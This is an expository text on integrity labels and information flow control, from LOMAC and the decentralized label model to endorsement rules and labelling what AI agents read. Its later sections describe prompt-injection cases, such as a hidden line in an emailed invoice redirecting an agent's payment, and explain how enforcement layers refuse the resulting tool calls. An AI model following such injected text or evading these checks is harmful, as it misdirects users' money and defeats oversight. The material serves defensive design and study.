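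Fraser reduced the number of unexpected failures by placing the boundary roughly where Unix already separates the administrator's files from everyone else's. Unix would already have blocked most of the changes that LOMAC blocks. The main difference is that if an attacker takes over a low process and gains administrator rights, LOMAC still keeps that process from changing high files.

Some programs nevertheless lost access that they needed. Fraser (2000), in a mailing-list message titled *LWM*, describes a failure he often saw in early prototypes when he ran `ps auxw | less`. In this command, one program lists the running processes and sends the list through a pipe to a second program, which displays it. The first program read some low system information, so its own level dropped to low. It could then no longer write to the pipe, which was still high, and the screen stayed empty.

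Fraser solved this by treating all the programs in one job as a single unit, so that their levels fall together, and by no longer checking the pipes between them. This worked for commands that users typed but caused problems for some scheduled jobs. A later test version gave pipes their own levels.

Other programs can do their work only if they stay high after reading low data. The system log collects messages from low programs in a high file, and a program that sets up the network connection changes high configuration files on instructions from a remote server. LOMAC has a short list of such programs that it never lowers. The list includes the remote login service, which administrators need to manage the machine from elsewhere, and a tool for copying downloaded software into the high area after an administrator has checked it. Fraser acknowledged that if an attacker takes over one of these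 programs while it is high, LOMAC will not stop that program from damaging the rest of the system.

Li, Mao and Chen (2007), in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, narrowed these exemptions. In their Linux system, the remote login service keeps its high level when it receives network traffic but loses it when it reads a low file. Low programs can also be given access to specific protected files, so that a web server can write its own logs. The team ran their research group's server this way for several months with a short list of exceptions. With the protection on, they could not install either of two well-known sets of hacking tools, even from a remote session with administrator rights. They noted, however, that the system trusts exempt programs without checking their code.

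There is little evidence that users would tolerate LOMAC. Fraser reports no formal usability study, but describes reinstalling LOMAC on the workstation of NAI Labs' chief scientist and forgetting to mention it. The scientist did not notice for 11 days, though he used the machine only lightly in that time. A large job, building the Linux kernel, took only 3.1% longer with LOMAC, but some small operations slowed by up to 16.4%. Programs could get around the protection by changing files through memory, and low-integrity programs could still damage each other's files.

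Fraser also tried three levels, with most users' files in the middle and the outside network at the bottom. This protected more of their work, but users had to run a separate text editor for files at each level and pick the right one each time. He left the feature out of the next version because he wanted LOMAC to stay largely invisible.

Grouping programs by job does not help when they communicate in other ways, such as over network sockets. The Linux system that Sze and colleagues built instead tracks the actual flows between programs and files. If reading a less trusted file would make a program lose access to something it is already writing, the system refuses to open the file. Otherwise, the program may read the file and drop to the file's trust level. A program still cannot read less trusted data and keep its access to what it was writing, but most software can handle being refused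 when it tries to open a file, before any file is half written.

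## Labels for parties who trust different people

Biba's policies and LOMAC both rely on a single authority to decide how trustworthy everyone is. Two companies that exchange data usually have no such authority in common and may disagree about whom to trust. A supplier may trust its own billing department completely while its customer does not trust that department at all, so a trust level of 2 means little unless the label also specifies whose opinion it is.

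### Labels with owners

Myers and Liskov (1997) proposed the decentralized label model in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*. In this model, a principal is a person, group, organisation or program in whose name labels and permissions are stated. A label is a set of policies, and each policy names its owner, the principal who imposes it.

A fuller account, Myers and Liskov's *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000), gives the example of Bob, who wants a program called WebTax to fill in his tax form but does not trust it with his figures. The firm behind WebTax, called Preparer, has a private database that it wants to keep from Bob. A secrecy policy lists an owner and the readers whom that owner allows. Bob's figures have the label {Bob: Bob} and the database has the label {Preparer: Preparer}. Anything that WebTax computes from both sources carries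 both policies:

{Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}

A reader must satisfy every policy, so at this stage nobody can read the results. Preparer has given its authority to the part of WebTax that releases the finished form, and that part removes Preparer's policy. The form's label is then {Bob: Bob}, so Bob can read it. WebTax cannot remove Bob's policy, because it does not have Bob's authority. Each owner can therefore declassify its own data without a central official and without weakening anyone else's policy. A single pooled list of readers would not allow this, because it would not record who imposed each restriction.

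Integrity policies list writers instead of readers. The label {Customer: Ann} means that the customer guarantees that only Ann could have affected the data. If a program combines that data with data labelled {Customer: Carl}, the result has the weaker label {Customer: Ann, Carl}. The empty label, { }, carries no guarantee and is at the bottom of the trust order.

A guarantee is useful only to those who trust its owner. Suppose an invoice is labeled {Supplier: Billing}, and the customer's payment program requires {Customer: Finance}. The program rejects the invoice, even if the supplier is honest, because the customer has guaranteed nothing about it. Someone with the customer's authority can endorse the invoice by adding a policy in the customer's name. Myers and Liskov note that this does not affect other principals unless they trust the owner of the new policy.

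### One set of labels with two orderings

Arden, Liu and Myers, in *Flow-Limited Authorization*, made principals and labels the same objects. In their flow-limited authorization model (FLAM), "Alice" is both a person with certain powers and a label for data that is as secret and as trustworthy as Alice's own. FLAM splits each principal p into p→, the authority to learn whatever p can learn, and p←, the authority to influence whatever p can influence. A label can mix parts from different principals, so data can be as secret as Alice's and as trustworthy as Bob's.

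These labels have two orderings. In the authority order, p is at or above q if p acts for q, which means that q trusts p to use q's powers. In the flow order, data may move from p to q if p acts for q's integrity and q acts for p's confidentiality. In other words, the recipient must trust the source's influence, and the source must trust the recipient with its secrets. Arden and colleagues describe the two orderings as being at right angles, as the extreme labels show:

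| Label | Authority order | Flow order |
|---|---|---|
| Secret and trusted | top | in between |
| Public and untrusted | bottom | in between |
| Public and trusted | in between | bottom |
| Secret and untrusted | in between | top |

For integrity alone, the authority order is the same as the trust order.

### Influence and joint vouching

Suppose Alice and Bob each write half of a report. Either could have put something false in it, so the report's trust label is the meet of Alice's and Bob's labels.

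Suppose Alice and Bob each check the entire report and sign it. The report can contain a false statement only if both of them fail, so anyone who trusts either of them can rely on it. A bank that requires two signatures can rely on it too. The report's trust label is the join of Alice's and Bob's labels, which is above both.

If Alice and Bob each have an independent 10% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 19%, and the chance that both are is 1%. Having both vouch for the data is worth much less if Bob signs whatever Alice has signed.

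FLAM writes these two cases with the logical signs for "or" (∨) and "and" (∧):

| How the data arose | FLAM | Trust order | Who could have corrupted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice or Bob could have influenced it | Alice ∨ Bob | meet (greatest lower bound) | either of them alone |
| Alice and Bob both vouch for all of it | Alice ∧ Bob | join (least upper bound) | only both together |

FLAM reverses the usual lattice notation, in which ∧ means meet and ∨ means join. It uses ∧ for join because Alice and Bob together have more authority than either has alone, and more authority is higher in its order. Arden, Gollamudi and colleagues (2021), in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization*, admit that they have "stubbornly held on" to this notation even though it sometimes causes confusion. It is safer to read ∧ as "and" and ∨ as "or".

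When a program combines data from p and q, FLAM gives the result this label:

(p ∧ q)→ ∧ (p ∨ q)←

Both p and q must agree to release the result, and either could have influenced it. This follows the usual rule of taking the join for secrecy and the meet for trust.

A single scale of trust levels cannot give extra weight to data that two people vouch for together. If Alice and Bob both have level 2, the join of their levels is also 2, so their two signatures count for no more than one. Labels that name principals can place "Alice and Bob" above either of them alone.

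A sealed-bid auction described by Cecchetti and colleagues, who use it to motivate a rule called nonmalleable information flow, shows how a joint label can be lost. Alice submits a bid, and an auctioneer whom both bidders trust endorses it from Alice's integrity to that of Alice and Bob together. After that, neither bidder can change the bid alone and keep the joint label. If Bob adds 1 to it, the new number's trust label is

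(Alice ∧ Bob) ∨ Bob = Bob

The number now has only Bob's integrity, because Alice did not approve the change.

Disjunction category labels, another format for parties who distrust each other, reduce such comparisons to ordinary logic. Each label has a secrecy formula and an integrity formula, both built from principals' names with "and" and "or". For integrity, data may go to a destination if the data's formula implies the one the destination requires. "Alice and Bob" implies "Alice", so data that both vouch for may go wherever Alice's endorsement is enough. Data that either could have influenced may not go there, because "Alice or Bob" does not imply "Alice". The same formulas can express a quorum, such as any two of three directors.

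### Why delegation can narrow authority but not widen it

Principals often let others act for them. Suppose a finance manager who can approve payments of up to £10,000 lets an AI agent approve payments of up to £1,000. If that agent delegates to a second agent and tries to give it a limit of £5,000, the second agent's limit must be £1,000, because the first agent cannot pass on more authority than it has. Otherwise, any agent could get around its limit by delegating to another. When authority covers several kinds of permission, the authority at the end of a chain is at most the meet of the authority granted at each step.

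One way to enforce this is with bearer credentials, tokens that give authority to whoever holds them, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in to a website. Arden and colleagues discuss systems in which a holder can add conditions, called caveats, to a credential before passing it on. A caveat might set an expiry time or restrict which internet address can use the credential. In one format, called macaroons, the holder computes a new cryptographic code from the old one with each added caveat, so later holders can add caveats but cannot work backwards to remove any.

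*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) uses tokens inspired by macaroons for AI agents that write software. Authority can only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. The system also labels data as trusted, sanitized, derived or untrusted, in descending order of trust. The tokens could not replace these labels because permissions do not record whether data can be trusted.

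### Why trust relations need labels too

Narrowing does not help if the wrong person can add a delegation to the chain. In an example from Arden and colleagues, the company Acme lets its employees read its trade secrets. The principal Emp represents the employees and delegates to Bob, who is one of them. Rival, a competitor, persuades Bob to delegate to it. Since Rival acts for Bob and Bob acts for Emp, Rival acts for Emp, and Acme's system allows the secrets to be released to Rival.

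Bob only changed who could act for him, which the decentralized label model allows even though he had no authority to declassify Acme's data. Delegation can raise trust in the same way. If the delegations also cover integrity, anything Rival writes counts as the work of Acme's employees, and a register that accepts entries from Emp will accept entries from Rival.

FLAM prevents this by giving each delegation its own label. Bob created the link to Rival, so the link has only Bob's integrity. When Acme's system checks whether Rival acts for Emp, it specifies how much integrity the answer must have. A positive answer would depend on Bob's link, so its integrity could be no higher than the greatest lower bound of the integrity of that link and the other links. That is too low, so the system refuses the release. The greatest lower bound limits trust in conclusions about who trusts whom, just as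 it limits trust in other derived data.

The computers that store delegations also count as influences. A dishonest machine can record that it acts for everyone and mark the record as fully trusted. But under FLAM's rules, an answer that relies on the record can have no more integrity than the machines that supplied it. Arden and colleagues proved this with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof.

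The request to relabel data also needs a label. Bob might copy Acme's client list into a file whose label names him rather than Emp. If Acme later fired him and Emp withdrew its delegation, he could still read the copy. FLAM blocks this relabeling because a request that Bob has influenced lacks the integrity to change the list's label.

Some trust relations are secret. In an example from Arden and colleagues, Alice gives her friends a credential for viewing a photo on a hosting service. Each friend who uses it reveals the friendship to the service. A delegation's label therefore specifies who may learn of the delegation as well as who could have influenced it.

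FLAC, a calculus by Arden and colleagues, builds similar checks into a small programming language. A program can create any delegation, but it can use one only where the program-counter label has enough integrity to speak for the principal granting the trust. For example, one function lets Bob act for Alice and then relabels one of her secrets so he can read it. If Bob could call this function freely, he could release all of Alice's secrets to himself. The compiler accepts the function only if its use is restricted to contexts with Alice's integrity.

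### Translating labels between two organisations

Labels that name principals still require everyone to use the same kind of label. Myers and Liskov warned that when two computers enforce their model separately, a careless choice of labels for the connection could let labels be "laundered by a round trip". The danger is greater when two organisations use different lattices.

Two organisations could merge their lattices into one, but in *Only Connect, Securely*, Bhardwaj and Prasad (2019) consider this unsatisfactory. The merged lattice could be enormous, and merging would mean verifying every program again. Each organisation would also lose some control over its own policy. Bhardwaj and Prasad instead keep both lattices and translate labels between them with a pair of functions, one for each direction.

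If data moves in only one direction, the translation between labels only has to preserve order, so that if one label is more trusted than another, its translation is never less trusted than the other's. This may not be enough when data also flows back. In one of Bhardwaj and Prasad's examples, a college's faculty share course material with a university's faculty, and the university's Dean of Colleges exchanges grade sheets with the college's Dean of Students. Each arrangement looks reasonable, but together they let information travel from the college's faculty through the university to the college's Dean of Students, which the college's own policy forbids.

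The same problem can raise a document's trust level. Suppose the company with the four-level scale exchanges documents with a partner that has only two labels, "checked" and "unchecked". The company sends both messages from verified outsiders (level 1) and its own records (level 2) as checked. It treats any checked document that comes back as its own record, so an outsider's message can rise from level 1 to level 2. The table compares this careless translation with two safe ones, showing the partner's label and then the company's level on return.

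| Original level | Careless | Safe agreement A | Safe agreement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | checked, then 2 | checked, then 1 | checked, then 2 |
| 2 | checked, then 2 | checked, then 1 | checked, then 2 |
| 1 | checked, then **2** | checked, then 1 | unchecked, then 0 |
| 0 | unchecked, then 0 | unchecked, then 0 | unchecked, then 0 |

Under the careless translation, a customer's message leaves at level 1 and returns at level 2. It can then change the supplier register, although nobody has endorsed it. Both functions preserve order, so checking each separately would not reveal the fault.

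Bhardwaj and Prasad prevent such faults by requiring the functions to form a Lagois connection, a structure from order theory. In the trust order, its conditions are:

1. Each translation preserves order.
2. Data that leaves either organisation and returns never has more trust than it started with.
3. Sending data out, back and out again gives it the same label as sending it out once, whichever organisation it starts from.

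For secrecy, the second condition is that a round trip never makes data less secret. A Galois connection, the better-known way to pair two order-preserving functions, guarantees the second condition only for data that starts in one of the two organisations, so data from the other can come back more trusted.

Agreements A and B meet all three conditions. In agreement A, documents from levels 3, 2 and 1 go out as checked, and the partner's label no longer distinguishes them. The company therefore has to give a returning checked document the greatest lower bound of the three levels, which is 1. Agreement B sends only levels 3 and 2 out as checked, so the company's records keep level 2 on their return, but messages from verified customers come back at level 0. The organisations have to negotiate which loss matters less.

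The third condition limits label creep. If each round trip lowered a document's label by one level, trust would never rise, but a document that went back and forth often enough would end up at level 0. With a Lagois connection, the first round trip may lower the label, but further round trips leave it unchanged.

Bhardwaj and Prasad extended the approach of Volpano, Smith and Irvine to prove that two systems connected in this way still satisfy noninterference. The proof assumes that each organisation's own system is secure and that both organisations trust the transfer mechanism. If the partner stamps documents "checked" without checking them, the translation cannot detect it.

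*Secure Information Flow Connections* (2020) gives methods for rebuilding an agreement after either side changes its lattice. It also shows that when two organisations' principals and acts-for relations are linked by a Lagois connection, so are the decentralized labels built from them.

Agreements that are each safe between two parties can still fail when combined. Suppose the company uses agreement A with one partner and agreement B with another, and the two partners accept each other's "checked" labels. A customer's message at level 1 goes to the first partner as checked, passes to the second as checked, and returns to the company at level 2. Ståhl, Gondelman and colleagues give a similar three-party example in *Formalisation and Extension of Lagois Connections for Secure Information Flow*, and prove that a network of such agreements is secure exactly when no loop through it, however long,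 breaks the policy of the organisation where it starts.

Networks without loops are always safe, but they can lose information about trust. If two organisations with detailed labels communicate only through a third with coarse ones, labels that both of them distinguish may merge on the way. A direct link between the two avoids this but creates a loop. Ståhl and colleagues show how to check such a loop.

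## Endorsement: raising a trust label on purpose

A meet never gives a result more trust than its sources have, so a system that only takes meets can never move data up the trust order, though ordinary work often requires it. The accounts agent must copy the amount due from a level 0 email into a payment order that requires level 2. On a login page, a stranger's password guess determines whether the system treats them as a trusted user. Biba's policies have no rule for raising a level, and LOMAC exempted whole programs from its checks to allow such work. Endorsement raises a label only at a marked point in a program, where someone can review the exception.

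Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), who designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for AI agents, tested how an agent performs with and without endorsement. They ran the agent three times on each of 16 simulated banking tasks in each condition. Using the language model Qwen3.7-plus, it succeeded in 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without. Using MiMo-v2.5, it succeeded in 31 with endorsement and 26 without. With so few tasks, the gap could be due to chance, but some requests are impossible without endorsement. In one of their examples, an agent must find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50.

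### Noninterference and what endorsement gives up

Suppose someone runs a program twice, with the same trusted inputs but different untrusted ones. If the trusted outputs always match, the program has noninterference for integrity. For a program P, any trusted input t and any two untrusted inputs w₁ and w₂, the condition is:

trusted part of P(t, w₁) = trusted part of P(t, w₂)

Noninterference for secrecy is the same test with secret inputs and public outputs. A payment program that takes both the account and the amount from the company's register passes the integrity test, because no email can change the payment. A program that takes the amount from an invoice fails it, even if every invoice is genuine, because a different invoice would change the payment.

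Programmers use endorsement to permit such failures deliberately. Cecchetti and colleagues proved that a weaker guarantee still holds in their programming language. If two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, either the trusted results match or the program endorsed something derived from those inputs. A reviewer who wants to know how untrusted data reached a trusted result therefore needs to examine only the endorsements. But this guarantee does not limit what a program may endorse, so researchers have looked for conditions that every endorsement should meet.

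### Robust declassification

In 2001 Zdancewic and Myers proposed the earliest of these conditions, robust declassification, which requires that an attacker have no influence over what secrets a program releases.

Suppose a program publishes the average salary of any group named in a request. Two employees, Ann and Ben, earn 40,000 and 60,000, but an outsider does not know who earns which. The table shows what the program publishes in each case.

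| Group named in the request | Ann earns 40,000, Ben 60,000 | Ann earns 60,000, Ben 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Ann's team, which is only Ann | 40,000 | 60,000 |

The two payrolls give the same result for a request for all staff but different results for a request for Ann's team, so the person who writes the request controls what the program reveals. Robust declassification rules this out by requiring that if an attacker cannot tell two secrets apart with one attack, they cannot do so with any other. Testing the condition takes four runs, because it compares two secrets under two attacks.

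The definition needs an exception for attackers who pass up information they could have learned. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a program that uses a secret yes or no to choose which of two messages from the attacker to publish. The attacker learns the secret by sending two different messages, but learns nothing by sending the same message twice. Because the program was meant to release the secret, they exclude "inept" attacks like the second from the comparison.

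Programming languages enforce robust declassification by allowing a release only if everything that influenced it has enough integrity. The salary program could not act on a request at level 0 until its programmer endorsed the request, perhaps after comparing it with a list of permitted groups. Robust declassification therefore depends on sound endorsements, but the languages that enforced it before 2017 placed no restrictions on endorsing secret data.

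### A password checker that admits the wrong person

Cecchetti and colleagues show the danger with a short password checker:

```
check_password(guess):
    endorsed := endorse(guess)
    result := (endorsed = password)
    return declassify(result)
```

The last line releases a little information about the password, because even "wrong" rules out one possible password. Since the guess influences that release, robust declassification requires the program to endorse the guess first.

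In the flawed version, the guess has the same secrecy label as the password, so the password itself may flow into the guess. Faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the system can then call the function with the real password as the guess and let in a visitor who doesn't know the password, without breaking the older rules.

The error is in the first line of the function. The program endorses the guess as if the visitor had thought of it, although the label allows it to contain something that the visitor could never have seen. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore proposed *transparent endorsement*, under which a program may endorse data only if whoever provided the data could have read it. Their rule for checking this is itself a limit on a greatest lower bound. In the trust order, let

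- a be the data's current trust label
- b be the label that the endorsement would give it
- r be the trust label of the principals whose authority is needed to read the data

The endorsement may go ahead only if b ⊓ r ≤ a.

For public data, r is the lowest label, so the test always passes. For a guess as secret as the password, b and r are both the label of the fully trusted system, and so is their meet. That label is above the visitor's, so the compiler rejects the program. Making the guess less secret, so that the visitor can read it, fixes this. Code elsewhere can then no longer put the password into the guess, because that would be a flow from secret to public.

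The rule also takes into account any secrets that influenced the decision to endorse, and it allows endorsement only in a trusted part of the program.

### The sealed-bid auction

The auction in which Alice's bid receives a joint label has the same fault. The auctioneer broadcasts her endorsed bid in sealed form, so that nobody can read it unless both Alice and Bob agree to release it. Bob can still win without learning her bid:

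1. Bob adds 1 to the sealed bid and submits the result, which has only his integrity.
2. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid to the joint label and broadcasts it.
3. The auctioneer declassifies both bids, and Bob wins by 1.

The release in step 3 satisfies robust declassification because both bids have high integrity by then. The mistake is the endorsement in step 2, since Bob's bid may depend on information that Bob cannot read. If each bid is secret to its own bidder, Bob cannot compute his bid from Alice's, because her secrets are not allowed to flow into a value that only he can read.

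The table applies the test to both examples.

| Data to endorse | Current label (a) | Needed to read it (r) | New label (b) | b ⊓ r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess as secret as the password | visitor | system | system | system | rejected |
| Guess the visitor can read | visitor | lowest label | system | lowest label | allowed |
| Bob's bid, sealed to both | Bob | Alice and Bob | Alice and Bob | Alice and Bob | rejected |
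| Bob's bid, secret to Bob | Bob | Bob | Alice and Bob | Bob | allowed |

In both examples, the stricter secrecy label makes the program less secure. A programmer who gives all data the most secret label possible, which is usually the safe choice, would introduce the fault.

### Nonmalleable information flow

Cecchetti and colleagues call the combination of robust declassification and transparent endorsement *nonmalleable information flow*. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn the encrypted form of one value into that of a related value, as Bob does when he adds 1 to a number he cannot read.

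Declassification requires a minimum level of integrity, so that attackers cannot choose what a program releases. Endorsement has the mirror-image condition, a maximum level of secrecy, which keeps secrets from influencing what a program trusts on an attacker's behalf.

An endorsed request is supposed to influence later releases, so a program that endorses anything can fail the simple definition of robust declassification. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore compare runs only up to the next endorsement or release, and only where earlier endorsements and releases produced the same values. They proved that every program their compiler accepts meets this condition. They also proved that data that is both secret and untrusted cannot affect anything public or trusted.

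This last result stops a leak that Wittbold and Johnson described in 1990. A program picks a random secret bit x and shows it to an insider. The insider replies with a bit y, and the program publishes x ⊕ y, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. Because outsiders do not know x, they should learn nothing about y from the published bit. But the insider can leak another secret bit z by replying with z ⊕ x, which makes the program publish z. The program has to endorse y before acting on it, and the test rejects the endorsement because y is secret and has no integrity.

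All three faulty programs pass the checks of earlier languages, including the original 2016 version of FLAC. Cecchetti and colleagues added their rules to the programming language Haskell, whose compiler then rejected the faulty auction and accepted the repaired one. They also used the rules to protect the login of a small web application for sharing memos.

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, criticise the 2017 definition for depending on where endorsements and releases appear in a program's code and on the complicated exception for inept attacks. They prefer a definition based only on what an attacker can achieve. A "real" attacker's changes to untrusted data may depend on secrets the attacker cannot see, but an "ideal" attacker's changes may not. A program is nonmalleable if, for every real attacker, some ideal attacker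 produces the same behaviour. The faulty auction fails this test because a real attacker can always bid exactly 1 more than Alice, while an ideal attacker cannot, having to choose a bid without using hers.

Kanniwadi and Myers use the same method to support concentrating reviews on endorsements and releases. They prove that, in programs their checker accepts, a powerful attacker can achieve no more than one who can influence only those statements.

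### Robust endorsement and the endorsed bit

Under transparent endorsement, untrusted data can still determine whether an endorsement happens. Garby and colleagues call the condition that rules this out *robust endorsement*. This condition matters for agents because a language model may write code while it works, and that code may itself contain endorsements.

As a partial defence, LLMbda does not let an endorsement give its result more trust than the code performing the endorsement has. If an attacker's email leads the model to write new code, that code runs with the email's low trust, and its endorsements have no effect.

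The defence fails if the program has already endorsed the email for some other purpose. The new code then runs as trusted code, and its endorsements have full force, so one mistaken endorsement can set off many more. To prevent this, Garby and colleagues add a mark to the labels, the *endorsed bit* E, which records that a value has passed through an endorsement. With U for untrusted, the integrity labels become:

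| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| { } | trusted, and never endorsed |
| {E} | trusted because of an endorsement |
| {U} | untrusted, and never endorsed |
| {U, E} | influenced by both untrusted and endorsed data |

The function `robust_endorse` stops the program if the value already carries E. Otherwise it removes U and adds E. Model-written code may call this function but not the basic endorsement operation. A result inherits E if any of its sources carries it, and nothing removes E. In the trust order, the absence of E works like passing one more check, "never endorsed", which a result passes only if all its sources do.

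The bit also spreads through decisions. Consider two programs, in which u1 and u2 are untrusted:

```
if endorse(u1) then endorse(u2) else nothing
endorse(if u1 then u2 else nothing)
```

Both programs produce the same value with the same label. But in the upper program, the attacker's u1 determines whether u2 is endorsed, while the lower program always performs exactly one endorsement. With the endorsed bit, everything computed inside the upper program's branch carries E, so its second endorsement fails.

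These programs also show why robust endorsement is hard to define, because no definition based only on a program's results can tell them apart. An alternative is to treat each endorsement as a visible event and ask what an observer learns from it, but Garby and colleagues think this fails for programs that use randomness. An observer may learn nothing when a program endorses an encrypted value, then learn a great deal when the key appears later. They therefore offer the endorsed bit as a working discipline, without a theorem stating exactly what it achieves. They did prove that endorsements in LLMbda cannot weaken its protection of secrets.

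Transparent endorsement and robust endorsement rule out different faults. Bob's bid fails the transparency test because it may contain a secret he cannot read, even if the auctioneer alone decided to endorse it. A public email passes the transparency test but fails the robustness test if an earlier endorsement of the same email led to the new endorsement.

The endorsed bit makes more work for whoever writes the security policy. A test that accepts trusted data now rejects endorsed data, so the policy writer has to revise every test that should accept both. But the bit also allows finer distinctions, since a tool that changes passwords could reject endorsed data while a tool that sends routine replies accepts it.

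A blocked endorsement also stops the program instead of letting it continue with the value untrusted. Garby and colleagues explain that testing for the bit with an ordinary "if" would make the rest of the branch untrusted, which would disable the endorsement inside it. An agent also could not do some legitimate two-stage work, such as endorsing an email's category and then using the category to decide whether to endorse an account number. This restriction would have had almost no effect on the banking tasks, because none of the agent's plans endorsed a value derived from an earlier endorsement.

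### Reconciling endorsement with noninterference

*The Duality of Information Flow* (Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich, 2026) argues that a language can have endorsement and declassification without giving up noninterference. The paper's labels record both what data depends on, such as "untrusted", and what it must not be combined with. A value marked "not untrusted" has no effect on the result of any computation that depends on untrusted data, unless an authorized function removes the restriction.

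That right comes from hiding what a label stands for. Inside the module that defines the label "secret", the label can stand for the empty set, so the module's own functions can drop it. Code outside the module cannot see this definition, so it has to treat the label as real and can release a secret only by calling a function that the module provides.

Gouni and colleagues prove noninterference for the rest of the program, assuming that these functions give equivalent outputs for equivalent inputs. The proof compares two runs rather than four because the types specify which data needs protection from which influences. Noninterference holds in full, but only for the program together with the functions it is allowed to use. A guess still determines who can log in, and someone still has to decide whether the function that permits this is a good one.

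They object that endorsing the guess in a password checker satisfies the usual rules but does little for security. The checker that passes the transparency test, for example, still lets a visitor try a million passwords. Their version marks the checker's answer "not untrusted", so a login page that handles a stranger's guess cannot use it directly. The only function that removes the mark limits how often anyone can call it, so the programmer has to deal with the danger of repeated guessing before the answer has any effect.

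Gouni and colleagues also point out that earlier work had no form of endorsement protected against untrusted influence, and suggest that researchers had avoided it because it upsets the symmetry between secrecy and integrity. Garby and colleagues address this gap with the endorsed bit.

### An endorsed value can still be false

Suppose the accounts agent endorses the account number in the fraudster's invoice, and the money goes to the fraudster. The endorsement still meets every condition. The fraudster wrote the number and can read it, so the endorsement is transparent. The user's level 3 instruction, rather than untrusted data, triggered the endorsement. The number carries no endorsed bit.

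Garby and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their banking agent. Their conditions ensure that trusted code makes the endorsement and that no earlier endorsement enabled it, but they do not determine "which account number crosses". They argue that the user justifies the endorsement, because telling the agent to pay the bill in a file authorises it to trust that file. This argument is reasonable when the user has seen the file or knows where it came from, but weaker for an invoice that arrived by email, because a user who asks the agent to pay a supplier has not agreed to pay someone imitating that supplier.

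A program can limit an attacker's influence by endorsing only values from a fixed list. If the list has n values, each endorsement lets the attacker choose at most log₂ n bits, so a list of eight email categories allows at most three bits. Account numbers and amounts have too many possible values for such a list.

Another approach is to check the content. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen and endorses a value only after comparing it with an independent expectation. A component that never sees the value works out from trusted sources what it should be: one exact value, a set of acceptable values or a pattern. An ordinary program then compares the two. Seip and colleagues avoid using a second language model to judge the value, because the value could contain text written to persuade the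 model to accept it.

They also call their method robust endorsement, but they use the term differently from Garby and colleagues. The untrusted value helps decide whether the endorsement succeeds, since it has to match the expectation, but it cannot influence the expectation or how the program compares the two. An attacker can make the endorsement fail but cannot get an arbitrary value through. On one set of tasks that included attacks, the agent completed 86.2%, compared with 18.5% for an earlier design, and no attack succeeded.

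How well the check protects against false data depends on how much the trusted sources already contain. The company's register contains the supplier's exact account number, so the fraudster's number on the invoice fails the check. The supplier's new number would also fail if the supplier had really changed banks. The register does not contain the amount due, so the company might only be able to check the amount against a pattern, such as a sum in pounds below some limit, and any false amount that fits the pattern would pass.

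## Labelling what an AI agent reads and writes

A value needs a label before anyone can decide whether to endorse it. In an AI agent, the enforcement layer, which is the ordinary program around the language model, keeps the labels and allows or refuses each tool call. Its job is harder than that of Denning's compiler, which can tell from the statement "c := a + b" that c depends only on a and b. A language model contains no such statements. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a model processes trusted and untrusted text together as one stream of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. The paper lists separating the influence of different sources as an open research problem.

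A hidden line in an email could change which tool the model calls, what amount it enters or whether it acts at all. Since any text the model has read may influence any output, the safe default is to label each output with the meet of the labels on everything the model has read so far. Costa and colleagues follow this rule because nobody can yet trace labels precisely through a model. They also mention a more permissive method, which finds the messages that influenced an answer and has the model answer again from those alone. The new answer can have a higher label, although the discarded messages may have affected which messages were kept.

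### The context label

The context label is the meet of the labels of all the messages a model has read in a session. Whenever a message arrives, the enforcement layer updates the context label to its meet with the message's label. *APPA* (2026) does this for trust and secrecy together.

This is Biba's low-water mark policy, with the model's session in place of the running program. Adding a message to the context corresponds to reading a file, and calling a tool corresponds to modifying one. The enforcement layer allows a call only if the context label is at or above the trust level the tool requires. Biba's main objection to the policy, that programs can lock themselves out of their own work, also applies here.

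Keeping the label low is easier to justify for a model than for many programs, because an agent usually sends the model the entire conversation at every step. An untrusted email can therefore influence every later decision in the session, whereas a program may read a file and never use it again.

The starting level depends on how far the designer trusts the tool descriptions, which the model reads before anything else. Costa and colleagues treat them as trusted. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) puts them at the bottom of a five-level order, below untrusted tool results, because a hostile tool provider can write the descriptions. If a context label used that order, every session with tools would start at the lowest level. Chinaei avoids this by tracking individual pieces of data instead of the whole context.

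### The supplier's invoice, step by step

Suppose the accounts department requires trust level 2 to send payments or change the supplier register, and level 0 to look things up. The agent processes the invoice as follows.

| Step | What happens | Label of the new text | Context label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to pay the invoice | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | The agent looks up the supplier in the register | 2 | 2 |
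| 3 | The agent opens the emailed invoice | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | The model requests a payment, which requires 2 | | 0: refused |

After step 2 the agent could still make a payment, but learning the amount lowers its trust level below what a payment requires. The enforcement layer refuses the payment even if the model took the account number from the register, because the email may have influenced the amount or the decision to pay. The same comparison of trust levels stops the agent from following a hidden instruction to change the register.

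Opening the email first does not help, because under Costa and colleagues' rules a tool's result also takes on the label of the request that produced it. If the model looks up a supplier in the register after reading the email, the result has level 0, because the email may have influenced which supplier the model chose.

The agent can still show the user what it found, since Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default. But if the user then asks it to pay another supplier a fixed sum, using only the register, the enforcement layer blocks that payment too. Kolluri and colleagues warn that a context label can quickly become too restrictive.

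*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) sets a minimum integrity level for operations, separately from the rules on secrecy. A person may approve sending a secret to a particular recipient, but that approval does not make untrusted data trusted.

### What can carry a label

The simplest choice is to give the whole context a single label. Systems can also label smaller pieces of data, or data that outlasts the session.

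| What carries the label | In the invoice example | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole context | everything the model writes after opening the email has level 0 | no need to know which text the model used | one untrusted message restricts all later work |
| A single value | the register's account number keeps level 2, and the amount has level 0 | trusted values stay usable | the system must know where each value came from |
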